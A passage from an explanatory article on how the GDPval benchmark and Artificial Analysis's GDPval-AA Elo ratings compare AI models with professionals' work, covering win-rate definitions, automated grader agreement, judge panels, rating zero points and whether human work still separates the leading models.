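| 40% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

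A model that submitted exact copies of the professionals' work would get the results in the last row of the table. The headline figure counts both wins and ties, so 50% is below parity whenever there are any ties. If 10% of comparisons are ties, a model that wins as often as it loses scores 55%. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons and won between 23.8% and 47.6%, depending on how many of the rest were ties.

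In their cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues also give win rates for OpenAI's models, which they define as the share of deliverables that experts rated better than the professional's. GPT-5 scored 39.0% and GPT-4o 12.5%. This definition excludes ties, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Claude's 47.6%.

### What a 50% rate leaves open

A score of 50% means that experts prefer the professional's work half the time, on self-contained tasks with precise instructions. Much of a real job is finding out what the task is. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GDPval also excludes work that depends on proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or talking to other people.

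The rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were catastrophic, a category that covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. In a pairwise comparison, a loss due to such a mistake counts the same as a loss due to a missing detail. In another 23% of the ratings, the experts reversed the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's work.

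The Decoder (2025) suggests that layout and visual design probably also swayed the graders. Claude was strongest on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, while GPT-5 led on plain text. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its files more carefully, including how they looked, its win rate rose by 5 points. Clients pay for presentable documents, so some of this effect reflects real quality, but the headline figure doesn't separate it from accuracy.

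### The automated grader

OpenAI also trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate the experts' comparisons. The researchers score a verdict as 1 if the model's work wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the professional's work wins. For an automated verdict $A$ and a human verdict $H$, agreement is the average of

$$1-|H-A|.$$

Opposite verdicts score 0 for agreement, and a tie against a win scores 0.5. The grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and experts' agreement with one another was 70.8%.

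Both figures, which differ by only 5 points, should be compared with the score of a grader that always chose the professional's work without opening a file. That grader would also score well, because the professionals usually won. The four OpenAI models in the cost analysis had an average win rate of 29%, so on their work it would score about 71% minus half the share of ties, or 66% if 10% of comparisons were ties. The 65.7% also covers other models, including Claude, on which always choosing the professional would score lower. Still, overall agreement is weak evidence that a grader can tell good work from bad.

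Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from a professional's. The grader was less reliable on OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because it favoured work like its own. It also couldn't properly grade 12 of the 220 tasks. It had no internet access, could run only Python, lacked some fonts and struggled with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts.

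### GDPval-AA

Few organisations can pay for 2,000 hours of expert grading every time a new model comes out. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the gold tasks with language models as judges and calls its version GDPval-AA. The tested models work as agents with a code sandbox and web search, and have up to 250 turns to produce their files.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, v2.1, uses a panel of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. For each comparison, one of the three compares two models' submissions for the same task, and no professional's work is included. Gemini judges every task with audio or video. After a first round of varied pairings, the software mostly pairs models with similar ratings, since those comparisons are the most informative.

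The company has changed both the judge and the zero point since it launched the benchmark:

- **First version:** Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. GPT-5 at medium effort had a rating of exactly 1000, so it was probably the fixed model.
- **June 2026:** Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000 and brought in a rotating panel of judges.
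- **September 2026:** Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the zero point again, to keep ratings steadier as new models joined.
- **Version 2.1:** DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at its maximum effort setting, has a fixed rating of 1600.

GDPval-AA once made up 20% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The company had halved that weight by version 4.3 and dropped the benchmark in version 5.0, though it still publishes GDPval-AA ratings.

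### Reading an Elo rating

If one model's rating is $d$ points above another's, its expected score against that model, with ties counted as half, is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

A lead of 400 points gives $1/(1+0.1)$, or about 91%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%.

The table applies the formula to some of the latest ratings in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The last column shows what the ratings would be if the company fixed DeepSeek at 0 instead of 1600.

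| Model | Rating | Expected score against the fixed model | Rating with DeepSeek at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 ± 26 | 82% | 266 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 ± 25 | 81% | 257 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 ± 27 | 81% | 256 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 ± 27 | 79% | 230 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 ± 24 | 77% | 209 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1733 ± 24 | 68% | 133 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1600 (fixed) | 50% | 0 |

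The 1600 is as arbitrary as the zero of any Bradley-Terry scale, so every expected score is the same on both scales. If every model's work, including DeepSeek's, got worse by the same amount, no rating would change. The fixed model also needs to be identified by version, because a later version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from October, has a rating of 1746.

The expected scores may not match the judges' raw votes. Artificial Analysis fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, a version of Bradley-Terry that allows for unreliable judges. Its usual form assumes that a judge reports the true preference with some probability and the opposite otherwise. If that probability is 90%, a model with a 400-point lead should win about 83% of the votes instead of 91%.

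In June, Claude Opus 4.8's rating went from 1890 on the old scale to 1638 on the new one, and GPT-5.5's went from 1769 to 1531, according to figures that systems-analysis.ru collected. The new zero point lowered both ratings by about 245 points, though neither model had got worse. Claude's expected score against GPT-5.5 barely moved, from 67% to 65%. That difference probably comes from chance or from other changes made at the same time, such as new judges and a turn limit raised from 100 to 250.

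### Whether professionals still separate the best models

With human work at 1000, the June ratings can be converted into expected scores against professionals.

| Model, June 2026 | Rating | Expected score against human work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1818 | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1638 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1531 | 95.5% |

Fable 5 would be expected to score 74% in a direct match with Opus 4.8, but their scores against human work differ by only 1.6 points. Detecting a difference between the models at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would take about 30 direct comparisons. It would take about 1,000 tasks per model if each were compared with human work instead, and GDPval's gold set has only 220.

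The late-2026 models would be even harder to separate by comparing each with human work. On the current leaderboard, 136 points separate first place from fifteenth, which gives the leader an expected score of 69% in a direct match. Suppose human work sat 800 points below the fifteenth model, close to its distance below Fable 5 in June. Over 220 tasks, the leader would lose to the professionals about once and the fifteenth model about twice. With these judges, then, human work is now too weak a baseline to separate the leading models, though it was a strong one for the models of 2025. Arena-Hard showed that very strong and very weak baselines both rank models badly.

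The model-to-model scale can still distinguish models whose ratings are far enough apart. The leader is clearly ahead of Qwen4 Max, but the top six are within 36 points of one another, which is about the margin of error for a difference between two ratings.

The 99.1% is much weaker evidence about human work than the experts' 47.6%. A panel of language models estimated it, and OpenAI's grader was least reliable on strong models from its own family. Artificial Analysis didn't explain in its June announcement how it rated the human work. Fable 5's rating also fell to about 1756 by July, according to systems-analysis.ru, as the pool of models changed.

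Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval as a test with no upper limit, because they could replace the human baseline with increasingly strong models. That would solve the saturation problem, but scores would no longer measure models against professional work, which was the reason for choosing the human baseline.

An evaluator could keep both by entering professionals' work as one more competitor. If models were spaced 200 points apart between 1000 and 1800, each would have an expected score of 76% against the one below, so none of these comparisons would saturate. Four such steps would connect human work rated 1000 to a model rated 1800. The result would depend on transitivity and on the judges valuing the same things at every step. Experts would also need to judge the comparisons that involve human work, or the human rating would reflect only language models' preferences. Those comparisons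 would mainly be at the bottom of the chain, so experts would spend far less time on them than on grading every new model.

Harder tasks are another option. In OpenAI's 2025 results, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Professionals may therefore still be a useful baseline for longer projects once they no longer are for the gold set.
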